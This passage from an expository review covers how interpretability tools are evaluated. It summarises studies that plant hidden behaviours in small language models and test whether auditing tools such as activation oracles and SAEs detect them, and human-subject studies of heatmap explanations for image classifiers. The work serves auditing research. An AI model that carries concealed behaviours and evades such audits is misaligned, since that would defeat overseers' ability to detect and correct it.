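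Known answers also need checking, because an investigator isn't wrong to miss a behaviour that a model barely has. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests 13 of the smaller models that come with *AuditBench*. Under criteria set in advance, a model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of the relevant situations and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

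### Whether the results carry over

The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the tool they are testing. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small language models, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

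The oracles revealed the habit in these models 41.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a second set of models to imitate the first set's answers. The second set picked up the habits to a similar degree, but the oracles revealed them only 16.3% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the first set's training texts had an unnatural style, which the oracles could detect, and that the second set learned from more ordinary text.

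There is no simple way to correct for this, because the ranking of the training methods depended on the habit, the model and the detection tool. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data, which should make a habit harder to find, sometimes made it easier. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a tool's score on models trained in only one way is weak evidence of how well the tool works.

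Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a piece of code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the language model Gemma said in 26 of 30 attempts that it returns numbers from 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number the code could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

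The researchers collected many such experiments and had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus always had the original conversation, and in some versions of the test it could also use SAEs, activation oracles or a tool that describes activations in plain sentences. All three had helped to uncover planted behaviours in earlier studies. Here, none improved its predictions, and the result was the same with models from OpenAI and Google as predictors.

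Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted habit often shows up as something out of place, such as activations related to a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation already, so a tool that identifies it adds nothing. The predictor needs the link between cause and behaviour, which the plain-sentence descriptions stated for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

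This is the most direct evidence that success on planted features may not carry over. The evidence is limited because the predictor could read activations but not change them, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do. The explanation also applies to coherence ratings, since a rater can correctly recognize that a latent is about parameter names without knowing that those names cause a mistake.

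### Predicting a classifier's decisions

Another kind of test uses a classifier's decisions as the right answers, so it needs no planted feature. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants to learn how a classifier decides. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's decisions, and most also saw heatmaps of the areas that supposedly mattered. They then predicted its decisions on seven new photographs without heatmaps, which could have given away the decisions without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

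One comparison group saw no heatmaps. The other saw heatmaps of what tends to catch the human eye, which had nothing to do with the classifier. This second group shows whether any colourful picture makes people pay closer attention.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, for both comparison groups and three of the six heatmap methods.

| What participants saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
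|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM made this much easier to discover. In the second scenario, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart. Saliency and SmoothGrad helped significantly, but Grad-CAM's advantage was not significant. In the third scenario, participants had to predict when a classifier would confuse two species of fox, and none of the six methods helped.

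The leaf experiment shows why a comparison group without explanations is necessary. Participants in that group were right 75% of the time because they learned from the photographs and decisions alone. If the results had been compared only with the 50% expected from guessing, even the unrelated heatmaps would have seemed very helpful.

Colin and colleagues also calculated a common automatic measure of faithfulness, which removes the areas a heatmap marks as important and records how far the classifier's score falls. Heatmaps that scored better on this measure were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. Heatmaps probably didn't help with the foxes because they show which areas the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the ear matters doesn't help if both species have similar ears and the classifier relies on a detail of their shape. Raters who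 look at a grid with heatmaps have the same difficulty.

### Convincing explanations and useful ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single decision with its explanation and judged whether the decision was correct. In the other, they saw four unnamed answers, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the second task, which is a fair baseline because participants without explanations would have had nothing to choose between.

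The table shows results for photographs of birds. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of each photograph with typical parts from training images.

| Method | Correct decisions that people believed | Wrong decisions that people believed | Right choice among four, when the classifier was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
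| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed BagNet's correct decisions most often, but BagNet came third when they had to choose among four answers. Grad-CAM did best on that task, though people also believed two thirds of the wrong decisions it explained. When the classifier was wrong, they found the right answer among the four Grad-CAM heatmaps only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

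The ranking of the four methods is less reliable than the general finding, because a poor score could reflect how the explanations were displayed as much as the method itself. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and for presenting the typical parts differently from how the classifiers use them. For ProtoTree, participants made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten steps, because the full explanation had overwhelmed people in a pilot.

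Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well they understood the method. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 once people saw how they had scored. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse. Raters who judge whether a unit is easy to understand never see a score that could correct their judgment in this way.

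Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a classifier without them only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars, where believing a wrong decision would do the most harm.
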